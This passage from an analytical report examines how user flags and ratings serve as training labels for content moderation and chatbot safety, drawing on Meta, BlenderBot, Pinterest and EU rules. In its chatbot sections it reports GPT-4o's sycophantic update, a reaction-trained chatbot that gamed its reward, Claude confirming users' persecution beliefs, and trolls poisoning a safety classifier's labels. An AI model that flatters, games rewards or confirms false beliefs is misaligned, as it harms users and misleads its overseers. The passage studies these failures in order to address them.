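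By the second quarter of 2026, about one view in 500 was of violent or graphic content that broke the rules, roughly three times the share before the change. The tripling doesn't measure the effect of the new policy, because Meta also changed how its reviewers labelled the samples behind these figures, and wars and attacks produce more violent footage. But Meta attributed part of the first increase to its work on reducing mistakes, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same cause for another increase that spring. Meta's explanations therefore link lighter enforcement to more exposure in this category.

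Meta began publishing its enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct, to show that it now makes fewer mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta estimates precision from samples that people label, and sometimes a second person reviews them and a third settles disagreements. The measure covers most enforcement actions.

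These figures suggest a modest improvement on the 10% to 20% error rate that Meta had estimated for December 2024, but by August 2025 the company said it had cut mistakes in the United States by more than 75%. Social Media Today points out that a company that removes far less will naturally make fewer mistakes. If 15% of removals were wrong before the change and 9% afterwards, mistakes would have fallen by 40% with the same number of removals. A 75% fall would also require about 58% fewer removals. This comparison is rough because the 75% figure covers the United States and the precision figures are global. Still, lower volume may explain more of the fall in mistakes than better accuracy does.

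Precision also leaves out every violation that Meta failed to remove. A platform could reach 99% by removing only the most blatant posts.

### Threats against members of Congress

Outside researchers can collect public comments, though they can't see Meta's samples. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published an analysis of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of Congress in the six months before and after Meta eased its moderation. According to The Star's *Watchdog*, the group found that violent threats had quadrupled and harassment had more than doubled. Lawmakers from both parties received more threats.

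The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) had already warned that Meta's changes could halt enforcement in 97% of key areas, so the group was not a neutral observer. Timing is a bigger problem, because the policy changed in the same month that a new president took office, and political anger could have risen whatever Meta did. A comparison with a platform that had kept its rules would have helped to separate the effect of the policy from that of the political change. Researchers can also collect only comments that are still online, so a rise could mean that people wrote more threats or that Meta removed fewer. Fewer removals would be a direct effect of lighter enforcement, but an increase in threats written might not be.

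Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". That doesn't contradict the finding about threats, because Meta's enforcement report covers threats separately, under violence and incitement. A platform-wide average also might not show the change. If comments about these lawmakers made up one in 10,000 views, and the share containing threats rose from 0.1% to 0.4%, overall prevalence would rise by 0.00003 percentage points, which is too small to see when Meta reports prevalence to the nearest 0.01.

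SMEX, a digital rights organisation, argues that the January changes affected how Meta assesses violations such as hate speech, so Meta's figures probably don't reflect what is happening on its platforms. If a company stops banning a certain insult, people can see it twice as often without any rise in the measured prevalence of hateful conduct. Meta's figures track how much content breaks its current rules, and the comment analysis tracks what one group of targets could see under their names, but neither isolates the effect of waiting for reports.

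### How unflagged harms drop out of the data

Waiting for reports also changes what future classifiers can learn. Moderators' decisions are selective labels, covering only the posts chosen for review. The labels were already selective when software chose many of those posts, because software finds mainly what it has learned to find. But users and software each tend to catch some posts that the other misses. If a platform stops searching for a type of abuse, its new labels for that abuse come only from posts that users flagged.

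A classifier trained on those labels can make the next set worse. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a month, including 10,000 open insults and 10,000 coded slurs that most readers don't recognise. Users flag 20% of the insults and 1% of the slurs. In the first month, moderators judge every flagged post correctly, so they confirm 2,000 insults and 100 slurs. The developer trains a model on these decisions. It catches 90% of insults but only 30% of slurs, because its training data contains so few slurs.

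In the second month, the platform saves money by letting this model close complaints about posts that it considers harmless. Meta has described something similar, using large language models to take content out of review queues when they are highly confident that it breaks no rule. Users flag the same numbers as before, but moderators now see only 1,800 of the insults and 30 of the slurs. A new model trained on that month's decisions still catches 90% of insults, but its share of slurs drops to 10%. (The catch rates are invented, but fewer examples usually mean worse detection.)

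| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Insults flagged | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Coded slurs flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Insults confirmed by moderators | 1,800 + 200 = 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Coded slurs confirmed by moderators | 100 | 30 |
| New model's recall on confirmed posts | 87% | 89% |
| New model's recall on all violating posts | 60% | 50% |

The developer tests each model on confirmed posts from the same month, held back from training. The first model catches 90% of the insults and 30% of the slurs in its test, or 1,830 of every 2,100 violations. The second catches 1,623 of every 1,830 in its own test. Measured recall therefore rises by almost two percentage points while true recall falls by ten. The second test is easier because the first model has removed most of the slurs from it.

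A small random sample would expose the problem. If moderators also reviewed 10,000 of the month's million posts, chosen at random without regard to flags or scores, they should find about 100 insults and 100 slurs, which would show that the two are equally common. The second model would catch about 90 of the insults and 10 of the slurs, so the developer would estimate its recall at 50%, give or take about seven points. Adding the sample would raise the number of slurs in the training data from 30 to about 130.

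From the sample, the developer can also estimate how likely users are to flag insults and slurs. About 20 of the 100 insults would have flags, but only about one of the 100 slurs. One flagged slur is too few for a precise estimate, but enough to show that users leave nearly all slurs unflagged.

The drawback is the amount of review work, since about 9,800 of the 10,000 posts would be harmless. A sample of 1,000 would take less work but would contain only about ten slurs. The platform could find more violations with the same number of reviews by sampling suspicious posts more heavily and weighting the results to correct for this.

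Random sampling helps only if the reviewers recognise violations. The example assumes they always do, but real reviewers might overlook a coded slur as easily as users do. Meta's measured prevalence for several kinds of content rose when the company improved reviewer training in 2025, so the earlier labels had probably missed some violations.

Meta already labels samples to estimate prevalence, so it has the means to break this loop. Meta doesn't say in its integrity reports whether it also uses those labels to train or test classifiers. Large language models may also reduce its dependence on flags. Meta trains them on its written rules, which may let them recognise violations that nobody has flagged. Meta credits such models with closing gaps in its enforcement against nudity on Facebook, where the prevalence of nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% by mid-2026.

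In March 2026, however, Meta said it would also use AI to help measure prevalence. If the model that removes content and the model that measures prevalence both fail to recognise a coded slur, posts containing it will stay on the platform and won't be counted in the prevalence figures. Regular checks by people who know the slur would guard against this.

### Reporting illegal content in the EU

How much a platform learns from reports depends on how hard they are to make, which EU law partly determines. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires services that host users' content to let anyone report material that they consider illegal. A notice should give the exact location of the content and explain why the person thinks it is illegal. The platform must acknowledge the notice, make a careful decision and tell the person the outcome. Politis' *Commission Warns Of Possible DSA Sanctions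 After Findings On Meta And TikTok* explains that a platform that fails to act after learning of illegal content may lose its exemption from liability.

A notice differs from an ordinary flag because it alleges that the content breaks the law, not just the platform's rules. A label that combines notices and flags is ambiguous. A moderator who rejects a notice because the post breaks none of the platform's rules hasn't shown that the post was legal.

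On 24 October 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had failed to provide simple ways to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025)). The reporting process had unnecessary steps and appeared to use "dark patterns", designs that steer people away from what they want to do. The Commission thought these could be "confusing and dissuading", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and might make Meta's system for removing illegal content ineffective. Meta denied breaking the law.

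Meta then offered changes, which the Commission made legally binding on 30 November 2026. European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* gives the company four months to carry them out. In The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the main changes are as follows:

- Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of needing 11 to 20.
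- The form will fill in the web address and the user's name if she is signed in.
- Users will choose from common categories, such as fraud or illegal goods, instead of writing a legal explanation.
- Meta will separate reports of illegal content from reports about its own rules, and stop urging people to consult a lawyer first.

Kitson (2026), in *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, reports that Meta could have been fined more than €12 billion. Kitson writes that the Commission will close the relevant proceedings once Meta has made the changes, but The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that the Commission has already closed these two parts. Investigations of misleading advertising, disinformation and the visibility of political content continue.

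The number of clicks could greatly affect how many people finish a report. If 10% of people gave up at each click, 81% would get through two clicks, 31% through 11 and 12% through 20. People who finish a long form are also unlikely to be typical users. Someone paid to get an activist's account removed is more likely to put up with 20 clicks than a user who happens to notice a scam. A shorter form should therefore bring in more reports from ordinary users, though it will also save time for anyone who files false ones.

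Replacing the legal explanation with categories can also lose facts that a moderator needs. Most users can't write a useful legal argument, but some know, for example, that a seller never delivers the goods. An optional text box would preserve that information without slowing anyone down. Meta has promised a text box for appeals and room for up to three files. This should help people whose posts Meta has wrongly removed, and each successful appeal could also correct a false label.

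Developers will need to treat the change as a break in the data. If reports of scams in the EU double after Meta introduces the new form, the form alone may explain the increase. A model trained on reports from before and after the change could also learn to associate European languages with illegal content, just because European users had a quicker way to complain.

### Teenagers looking for the controls

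A two-click form still takes longer for users who don't know where to click. *Available but Not Usable* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the shortest route to various controls with the routes teenagers took. In November 2025, two of the researchers worked through six tasks on TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, using accounts whose birth dates put the user under 18. The tasks included reporting content, making an account private and deleting an account. For each task, they recorded the fewest clicks needed and the screens and pop-ups along the way.

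Eleven teenagers aged 14 to 17 then attempted the tasks on two platforms they used regularly. They shared their phone screens and said what they were looking for as they went. Most attempts took more effort than the expert route, and the researchers found recurring dark patterns.

That result covers all six tasks together, so it doesn't show how much harder reporting was than the experts' route suggested. The experts also always began at the home screen, while the teenagers began wherever the previous task had left them, which could have lengthened or shortened the teenagers' routes. One of the researchers, Colin Gray, has done paid expert work on legal cases about social media, though the paper describes that work as independent of the study.

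In other ways, the study probably made the tasks easier than in real life. The teenagers knew a control might exist because a researcher had asked them to find it, and they could get a hint when they were stuck. A teenager who has just received a threatening message has no such help and may stop after the first wrong menu. Regulators who count only the clicks on the shortest route will underestimate how many people give up. Testing the form with people who have never used it would be a better check on Meta's new design than counting clicks.

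### Trusted flaggers

Article 22 of the DSA requires platforms to give notices from accredited trusted flaggers priority over those from ordinary users. Applicants must show that they have relevant expertise, are independent of the platforms, and report accurately and objectively. There were 46 trusted flaggers when Sekwenz and colleagues sent out interview invitations in October 2025, and regulators accredited ten more soon afterwards. The researchers interviewed representatives of seven, whose work included consumer protection, online abuse, and harms related to identity or belief.

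Their notices should make much better labels than ordinary flags. Staff at these organisations check the content against the law, record its address and save evidence. One organisation requires two people to assess each item. But accuracy may vary with the subject. A representative who worked on counterfeits and similar violations reported a very high success rate, and said such cases are "a little more black and white" than political content.

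Trusted flaggers receive no extra funding for flagging. One interviewee described it as a task added to existing duties, with no budget, and another organisation gives it to "whoever has time". Some potential applicants don't apply because they know the work is unpaid. The supply of expert labels therefore depends partly on which causes already have organisations that can afford to do it.

Platforms add to that work. One interviewee said that Meta accepts only 20 web addresses at a time, so staff must split a large case into many reports and track each one in a spreadsheet. Before the DSA, the interviewee's organisation sent its reports by email. Another platform accepted ten addresses at a time, through a link that expired after an hour. Such limits reduce the number of labels without improving them, and they could break up evidence that makes sense only as a whole, such as 60 accounts running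 the same scam.

Data on these reports is also hard to find. Platforms have to submit explanations of their moderation decisions to a public EU database, which records whether a trusted flagger prompted the decision. One interviewee thought fewer than ten of their organisation's reports appeared there, although it had made dozens. Another suspected that platforms had recorded removals as breaches of their own terms instead of as illegal content. A third described platforms replying that content reported as illegal did not violate their terms of service.

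The researchers interviewed only the flaggers, so the platforms may have other explanations. If the interviewees are right, a researcher who used the database to collect expert labels would miss many of those labels and might record some illegal posts only as violations of platform rules. The platforms could avoid this by keeping the original notice with the decision, including the law the flagger cited.

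Even complete records would contain selective labels. Several organisations use software to search for suspect content, and others start with reports from the public. One organisation receives 90% of the reports it handles through an online form. Expert review can remove mistaken reports, but it can't recover abuse that neither the software nor the public has flagged. Some content is also difficult to document. Interviewees mentioned Instagram posts that disappear and accounts that link to illegal material on other sites.

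Each trusted flagger can act only in the area for which a regulator has accredited it. Sekwenz and colleagues expect under-represented communities to be among those left without a trusted flagger, because nobody funds the expertise and time needed to become one. Trusted flaggers cannot use the system to report harmful content that is legal, even if they consider it highly problematic. That almost certainly includes remarks like the one that upset Bejar's daughter, which told her to get back to the kitchen.

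## Chatbots: learning from users who rate and report replies

Developers can use people's ratings of a chatbot's replies to train both the chatbot and the classifier that screens it. Errors in the ratings can then change what the chatbot writes as well as what the company removes. A reply is also usually read only by the person who requested it, so its ratings come from fewer people than flags on a public post do.

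In August 2022 Meta opened BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot, to adults in the United States, partly to collect such feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how users could press thumbs up or thumbs down beside each reply. A thumbs down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, and other. Only "rude or inappropriate" resembles a flag for harmful content. A safety classifier screened replies before users saw them, so users could flag only the replies it had let through.

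### How often users flagged BlenderBot 3

In an early trial, users marked about 15 of the largest model's 9,197 replies (0.16%) as rude or inappropriate, and about six of a smaller model's 15,088 (0.04%). Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports a rate of 0.11% for the first days after the public launch, based on 260,000 messages. The press still reported offensive replies. Fortune (2022), for example, described a screenshot in which the bot appeared to call Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich".

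Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed about 2.8 million replies from the first three and a half months. Users marked about 0.1% as inappropriate. This low rate partly reflects how seldom people flagged, since paid crowdworkers who read a sample judged 1.1% inappropriate. The crowdworkers also read all 2,272 replies that users had marked inappropriate, and by majority vote rated 45.8% of them good.

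About 30,000 replies, then, were inappropriate by the crowdworkers' standard. Users flagged at most 1,230 of them, so recall was at most about 4%, close to the 3% suggested by Stack Overflow's raters.

Recall also depended on the user's intent. Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if the safety classifier had classified more than 5% of its messages as unsafe. Many users in these conversations were insulting or goading the bot.

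| | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Replies crowdworkers judged inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| Replies users flagged as inappropriate | 0.099% | 0.104% |

Inappropriate replies were four times as common in the adversarial conversations, yet users flagged replies as inappropriate at almost the same rate as in the other conversations. A likely reason is that users who were trying to get an offensive reply were pleased when they got one, and so were less inclined to flag it. Adversarial users also gave less of every other kind of feedback, but they complained about nonsense and irrelevance only about a third less often, which is too small a difference to explain the missing flags.

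### Helpers and trolls

Some users may also give false ratings on purpose. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) studied how to train a safety classifier when honest users ("helpers") and saboteurs ("trolls") both supply the labels. Its benchmark, SafetyMix, starts from 30,000 messages that crowdworkers wrote and labelled safe or unsafe. For each test, the researchers drew 200 training messages and divided them among simulated users, with about ten messages each.

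Half of the users were helpers, who labelled everything correctly, and the other half were trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time, so about 40% of all the labels were wrong. Other tests used trolls who called everything safe, or everything unsafe. "Gaslight" trolls supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise as unsafe, and called them all safe.

The filtering methods start with the same check. The researchers split the training data into parts, train a model on all but one part, and compare its predictions with the users' labels on the part left out. They repeat this for each part. The methods differ in how they treat disagreements:

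- Example removal drops every message whose label disagrees with the model.
- User removal drops all the messages of anyone who disagrees with the model too often.
- The combined method drops the worst users entirely, then drops the remaining users' suspect messages.
- The soft method scores each label partly on the user's other labels, and drops labels with low scores.

The soft method's score is

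score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

where trust is the probability that the model gives to the label the user chose. With α at 0.5, a doubtful label with a trust of 0.4 scores 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.3 if they average 0.2. A cutoff of 0.5 would keep the first and drop the second.

The researchers tested each resulting classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The table gives the average of its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so a classifier that classified every message as safe would score 50%.

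| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who say "safe" | Trolls who say "unsafe" | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Example removal | 5% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| User removal | 6% | 23% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Combined | 5% | 12% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft | 4% | 15% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of troll labels | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

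Ju and colleagues conclude that methods which consider a user's whole record work best. The combined method fits this conclusion, since it beat example removal against most kinds of troll. But dropping whole users did worse than example removal against ordinary trolls, because it also discards the messages a troll labels correctly, which is a significant loss when there are only 200 messages.

A user's record is better evidence of trolling than a single label that differs from the model's. Suppose the first model is right 70% of the time. Its labels will differ from 30% of a helper's labels and 62% of an ordinary troll's. If half of the users are trolls, one mismatch raises the probability that a user is a troll from 50% to only 67%. Seven mismatches in ten labels raise it to 96%, provided the model's mistakes are independent.

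### When a user's record does not help

If each user gives only one label, the soft method has no other labels to average, and the user-level methods can do no better than judging each example separately. Ju and colleagues did not test this case, but real records are often short. In the BlenderBot data, conversations with at least one rating averaged about 2.5 ratings, compared with ten labels per user in SafetyMix. A troll could also avoid building a record by opening a new account for every rating.

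None of the methods beat ordinary training against gaslight trolls. User removal did worst, with a 38% error rate, even though every label it removed in that test was wrong. The researchers suspect the classifier had too little to learn from, because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such difficult unsafe messages.

The methods also assume that the first model is right more often than the trolls. If an organised group supplies most of the labels on a subject, the model will learn the group's standard and treat honest users as trolls. Reporter-reliability scores have a similar weakness when moderators' decisions are wrong.

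Ju and colleagues tested the soft method on real BlenderBot conversations, where it was better than example removal at finding poor messages. But the test used messages users had typed to the bot rather than ratings they had given it.

### What the ratings taught

Xu and colleagues later ran the missing test by training classifiers to tell good replies from bad ones, using 94,428 thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, 22,928 paid labels, or both. For some versions, they first removed users whose ratings disagreed too often with a model's predictions. The second column of results gives accuracy on a separate test of safe and unsafe messages.

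| Training labels | Good or bad | Safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| User ratings | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| User ratings, filtered by user | 82.0% | 79.7% |
| Paid labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Paid labels and filtered ratings | 89.2% | 87.6% |
| Paid labels, user ratings and safety datasets | 87.5% | 98.2% |

Filtering helped much less than it had in SafetyMix, and it hardly changed accuracy on safety. Paid labels did far better with a quarter as many examples, though the comparison favours them somewhat because crowdworkers also supplied the answers for the tests. Adding filtered ratings to the paid labels lowered accuracy on safety by almost three points, probably because users marked a reply as inappropriate in only about 2% of all ratings. Most of the rest were likes or complaints about nonsense and irrelevance, so the classifier was learning mainly about quality.

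The same problem appeared when the researchers trained a small version of the chatbot to imitate replies that their best classifier rated good and avoid those it rated bad. The share of replies rated good rose from 83.3% to 90.4%, but the share of safe replies in the most adversarial conversations fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then added examples that trained the chatbot to change the subject only in unsafe conversations. The share of safe replies in the most adversarial conversations rose to 99.6%, as measured by the team's own safety classifier.

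Users don't rate most replies, so a developer who treats unrated replies as approved faces the same problem Stack Overflow had of learning from positive and unlabelled data. Ju and colleagues left open whether to count unrated replies as good or ignore them.

### Complaints in conversation

Users who never rate or report a reply often give feedback in their next message, for example by asking the chatbot to label an axis it left unlabelled. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied this kind of feedback in two public collections of conversations with language models. The researchers labelled 108 conversations by hand and found that feedback made up more than half of users' later messages and that praise was rare.

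Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones, and the researchers found people praising models for not refusing inappropriate requests. Some used praise to coax a model past its safety rules. A developer who rewards praised replies would therefore reward some failures to refuse. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before complaints as before praise, so most complaints probably weren't from people whose harmful requests had been refused.

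Training on the feedback gave mixed results. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite replies that users had complained about, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two smaller models on the results. Using the complaints improved scores on a test of short questions in three of four comparisons, but lowered scores in all four on a test of longer, harder questions. Some of the noise came from the automatic detector, which missed nearly two-thirds of the messages that contained feedback. About four in ten of the messages it picked out contained none.

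Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the evaluations are partly at fault. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by changing a command so that it deleted all users instead of only inactive ones. A strong model fixed 95.6% of the errors when told how to correct them, compared with 86.3% when told only to improve the answer. For a weaker model, the correction instructions raised the rate from 42.7% to 77.9%. With complaints from real conversations, the strong model's rate rose from 70% to 89%. Yet in the real cases that it fixed only with the complaint, an AI judge preferred the fixed answer just 34% of the time.

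The inserted errors are better evidence than the real cases, where human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on what had been fixed. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue convincingly that complaints contain information a model lacks. But they discarded praise, and also about half of the complaints, because a model judged those irrelevant to other users. Complaints can help correct replies that users dislike, which leaves out harmful replies that users like.

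### The agreeable ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because its replies were too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies to a prompt, scoring the replies with several reward signals, and making higher-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

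Suppose a frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs up, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and has an 80% chance. If the ratings count half as much as the main signal, the frank reply scores higher overall, 1.05 to 1.00. If they count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.4 to 1.3. This can happen even when users rate sincerely, because they may like being flattered.

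OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and the company's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy. In its first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before release, small trials with real users, which also counted thumbs up and thumbs down, suggested that people liked the new model. A signal that favours flattery in training will also favour it in testing. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results.

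Ratings can also mislead because of when users give them. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a chatbot to earn "love" reactions, which users tended to give at the end of a conversation. The share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye for no reason.

### Harm the user enjoys

Users flag replies they object to, so a harmful reply that the user enjoys gets no flag. It may even get a thumbs up, which is worse for a classifier than no rating because it labels the harmful reply as good.

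In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgments on the user's behalf, or take over personal decisions. Claude confirmed elaborate stories of persecution in some conversations and wrote romantic messages in others, which users apparently sent word for word. Severe cases were rare, with the most common type appearing in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

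In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a thumbs up more often than usual. The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, so this doesn't prove that users preferred being harmed. But a developer who used these ratings as safety labels would mark the worrying conversations as safe more often than ordinary ones.

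Asking people again later would catch some of this harm. Sharma and colleagues found users who regretted sending messages the chatbot had written. One said, "I should have listened to my own intuition". But most users who had acted on false beliefs that the chatbot supported still held those beliefs, so they would probably have given the same thumbs up a month later. Other harms fall on people outside the conversation. If a chatbot helps someone write threats to a former partner, the partner never sees the chatbot's reply and so can't flag it.

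### What developers disclose

Xu and colleagues released about 5.9 million messages and 154,000 pieces of feedback from Meta's BlenderBot, and described how they retrained its safety classifier. They used flags mainly to choose what people should review. Crowdworkers checked every reply flagged as inappropriate, along with samples of other messages, and the researchers trained the classifier on the crowdworkers' labels. On data from the public site, the classifier's F1 score for unsafe messages rose from 51 to 98. The old score was low partly because the old classifier had already screened the replies, so any unsafe ones left were those it had missed.

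OpenAI said in 2025 that it used ratings to train ChatGPT and to compare versions of it. It also described safety tests that included simulated malicious users, questions about suicide and health, and attacks by expert testers. It did not say in that account whether users' reports of harmful replies train or test its safety classifiers, how many reports it receives, or how many it upholds. Sharma and colleagues used Anthropic's ratings to study conversations, not to train a classifier. Without figures on reports, outsiders can't calculate the precision of users' flags on ChatGPT or Claude, though they can for BlenderBot.

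## Pinterest and Bluesky: measuring harm without relying on flags

A platform can estimate how much harmful content people see without user reports by labelling a sample of what it showed them, as Meta does for its prevalence figures. Platforms used to do this rarely because human review is slow and expensive. Pinterest, where people save images and videos called Pins, now does it every day, using a language model to label the sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for over a year. All five authors work at Pinterest.

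Dobi and colleagues give three reasons why reports alone are not enough. People under-report many harms, some users don't report content they were looking for, and rare violations draw too few reports to show a trend. Across Pinterest's policies, prevalence correlates only weakly with the number of reports that moderators confirmed. The researchers don't publish the correlation, and a weak one doesn't prove that the reports are the problem. But those reports come from very few people. By Pinterest's count, fewer than 0.03% of monthly users in the first quarter of 2023 reported a Pin that the company then took down.

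### Sampling what people saw

Pinterest defines prevalence as the share of a day's views that went to violating content:

prevalence = Σ CⱼYⱼ / Σ Cⱼ

Cⱼ is the number of views item j received that day, and Yⱼ is 1 if the item breaks the policy and 0 if it doesn't. A violating Pin with 10,000 views therefore counts as much as 10,000 violating Pins with one view each.

Most views are harmless, so a purely random sample would contain few violations. Pinterest instead draws more heavily on items that its existing safety models consider risky. In its usual setting, an item's chance of selection in each draw is

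pⱼ = Cⱼ(sⱼ + ε) / Σ Cₖ(sₖ + ε)

where sⱼ is the risk score and ε is a small positive number, which ensures that even an item with a very low score can enter the sample. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

The sample now contains far too much risky content, and Pinterest corrects for this by dividing each item's contribution by its chance of selection. This is inverse-probability weighting. The estimate is

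estimated prevalence = Σ (CᵢYᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (Cᵢ / pᵢ)

with both sums running over the sampled items. Per view, an item with a score of 0.9 is about nine times as likely to enter the sample as one with a score of 0.1, and it then counts for about a ninth as much.

As a simplified example, suppose a platform had a million views yesterday. Its models rated 10,000 of them as risky, and the platform samples 500 of those and 500 of the rest.

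| | Risky views | Other views | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Views sampled | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Violations in the sample | 100 | 1 | 101 |
| Views each sampled view represents | 20 | 1,980 | |
| Estimated violating views | 2,000 | 1,980 | 3,980 |

The raw rate in the sample is 10.1%, but the weighted estimate is about 0.4%. A single item accounts for half of that estimate. If the sample had missed it, the estimate would have been 0.2%, and if the sample had included a second item like it, the estimate would have been 0.6%.

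A confidence interval shows how fragile this estimate is. The usual formula gives a 95% interval from 0.01% to 0.79%, but it works badly when one group contains a single violation. The lower end is implausibly low, because the risky views alone account for about 0.2%. An exact method for rare events gives roughly 0.2% to 1.3%. Sampling 5,000 of the other views and finding ten violations would leave the estimate at 0.4% but narrow the interval to about 0.27% to 0.53%.

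A plain random sample of 1,000 views would have been as precise as the sample in the table, even though it would have contained only about four violations instead of 101. This is because half of the violating views had low risk scores, and the platform sampled low-scoring views at half the rate that a plain random sample would have. Oversampling risky content therefore improves the estimate only if most violations have high risk scores, and only up to a point.

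Dobi and colleagues found the same limit in a simulation with 10,000 labels. Moderate use of the scores raised the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the interval by 46%. With extreme use, a fifth of the sample violated the policy, but the interval was nearly three times as wide as with moderate use. On Pinterest itself, the scores multiplied the share of violations in the sample by six to eleven, but we can't tell from this how much precision improved.

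This weighting works because Pinterest sets the chances of selection. Stack Overflow could not have corrected its flags this way, because nobody knew how likely users were to flag a condescending comment. Even when the researchers made the simulated risk scores much less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth, though the interval widened by 63%.

### A language model as the judge

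For each sampled item, the language model receives the images or video frames, the text and a written policy that Pinterest's experts have reviewed. It returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. Before Pinterest uses a new measure, it tests the model on a "gold set" of items that experts have labelled and compares the model's prevalence estimates with those from a majority vote of three human reviewers. Once the measure is in use, people check a random part of each day's sample.

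On expert-labelled items, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', and its F1 score within about 0.5%. Labelling was about 15 times faster and more than ten times cheaper than with human review alone. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports that it was over 30 times cheaper, but there the model replaced three reviewers per item. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for a typical policy, which should let it detect changes in prevalence of about 5% to 6.5% from week to week.

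Even a model about as accurate as a human reviewer can mismeasure the prevalence of a rare violation, because its false positives can outnumber the real violations it catches. Suppose 1,000 of a million views violate a policy. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly labels 0.1% of the harmless views will count 900 real violations and 999 false ones. The measured prevalence will be 0.19% instead of 0.1%.

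If the platform knows the model's recall r and its false positive rate f, it can undo the error with a formula from epidemiology:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this is (0.0019 − 0.001) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. f is hard to estimate. If experts checked 10,000 harmless items and f were 0.1%, they would expect to find ten mistakes, but chance could easily produce from 4 to 17. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected figure and applies the formula only when false positives become a noticeable share of the total.

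The choice of model and prompt also matters a great deal. Tian and colleagues tested several models on adult content. With one prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall was 22.5 percentage points higher than a single human reviewer's, but its false positive rate was 47.7 points higher. GPT-5, with a prompt designed to avoid false positives, matched the reviewer's false positive rate, but its recall was about ten points lower. The gold set is full of unusual and borderline items, so error rates on ordinary Pins would be much lower. That is also why Pinterest needs the daily human checks on its real sample. Outsiders can rerun the simulation but can't check the real measure, because Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures confidential.

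### Where Pinterest does use flags

According to VentureBeat, Pinterest enforces its rules with classifiers trained on millions of Pins that people had reviewed. Some of these Pins came from user reports, and others were sampled by models. The sampled Pins include examples that nobody reported, though the models may have missed other unreported examples.

The company also said that reports of violating content per view had fallen by 52% since it introduced the technology in autumn 2019. This is weak evidence that people saw 52% less violating content. A classifier trained partly on reported Pins should be best at removing the kinds of Pin that users report, so reports could fall sharply while other violations stayed as common. The prevalence measure can test this, because the risk scores affect which items the language model labels but not how it labels them.

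Flags still help check the language model, but only by helping to determine what the experts review. Tian and colleagues list user reports and prevalence samples among the sources of candidates for the expert gold set. Pinterest then favours candidates that look unlike anything already in the set.

### ModerationBench

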